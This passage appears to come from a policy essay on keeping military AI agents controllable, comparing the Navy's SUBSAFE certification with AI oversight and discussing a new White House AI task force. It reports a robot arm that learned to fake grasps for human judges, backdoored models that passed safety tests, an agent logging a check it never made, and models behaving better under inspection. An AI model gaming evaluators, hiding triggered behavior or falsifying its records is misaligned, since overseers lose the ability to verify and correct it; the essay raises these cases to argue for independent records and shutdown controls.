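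CNAS describes experiments in which a system learned to look correct. In one, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they encountered a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a trigger, but the experiment shows that passing safety tests does not rule one out.

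CNAS adds that hidden faults may be more likely to appear in war, because an enemy tries to create conditions the system has never encountered. A commander might therefore find that the agent behaves much worse in combat than it did in exercises.

The adviser should still open with the reliability argument, because it describes the danger in terms commanders already use. The adviser then has to explain why more trials will not settle the matter, preferably by cutting the data feed in front of the officials and letting them compare the two logs. Watching the agent record a check it could not have made would do more than a failure rate to show them that its own records are useless as evidence. The adviser should then ask only that a separate program record the check and that the agent be unable to write to that record.

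### How the Navy keeps unsafe submarines from diving

The Navy's SUBSAFE program works this way. It certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in, and a submarine without a valid certificate may not operate normally at depth. The program does keep submarines from operating. The attack submarine USS Boise lost its certification to dive in 2017 because the Navy had no shipyard ready to overhaul it, and it then spent years in port.

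The program began after USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that before the sinking, the Navy had used ultrasound to test 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, and that 14 percent fell below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been bad, but the Navy sent the boat to sea anyway. Investigators believe that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

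The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, in December 1963. Sullivan testified that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The program depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a record of a test or measurement that someone else can verify. If the record for a critical part is missing, the Navy does not certify the boat, even if the part is good. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a requirement to meet a deadline, because separate engineers decide which technical solutions are acceptable. A safety office audits the work.

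These rules reduce the need for courage and foresight. A missing record is enough to hold a submarine back, so nobody has to convince an admiral that it will sink. Managers know the requirement years in advance and can plan for it. Reporting a gap is a routine part of an inspector's job, and anyone who wants to proceed without the evidence has to explain why. In the test case, the agent's own entry would not count as objective evidence because nobody could verify it, and the agent would stay out of service until a separate record existed.

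Copying the program for AI would be difficult. Engineers know what a sound pipe joint looks like, and inspecting a joint does not change how it behaves. Alignment has no agreed measurement, and an AI model may behave better when it is being inspected. A company may also replace a model several times in the years between a submarine's overhauls. A workable rule would have to cover a few things that people can check, such as whether an independent program keeps the records and whether an operator can shut the agent down. Such a rule would make it much harder for an agent to conceal the consequences of a wrong objective, though it would not show that the objective is right.

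The Navy also had a wreck, a death toll and a probable cause that most people accepted. Officials disagree much less about Thresher than about Minab, where the department has yet to say what went wrong. If an AI accident happens, advisers will need a public account of it to get anything like SUBSAFE.

### The Super Intelligence Force

AI warnings could now also go to the White House. On October 4, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. It is separate from the CDAO, which has a similar new name. Three weeks before the announcement, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters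 reported.

The Force could draw warnings away from the department. An official who receives an awkward report about losing control of AI could forward it to the White House as a national question and consider the matter closed. The Force is only two months old, so there is little evidence yet that this is happening. It is a plausible risk because the intelligence director does not command the armed forces and so could not order the Air Force to delay an agent. A report on one headquarters' log might also look trivial to a group set up to think about superintelligence.

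The Force could instead be useful if the Secretary rejected a warning, because it might bring the warning to the President, who can overrule the Secretary and who wrote the requirement that military AI be controllable. Some of the country's largest intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so Clayton's staff could hear about a faulty agent from people who already work with classified military networks. The advisers could guard against a warning getting lost between the Force and the Deputy Secretary by sending it to both on the same day and asking the Deputy Secretary in writing to reply before the agent's fielding date.
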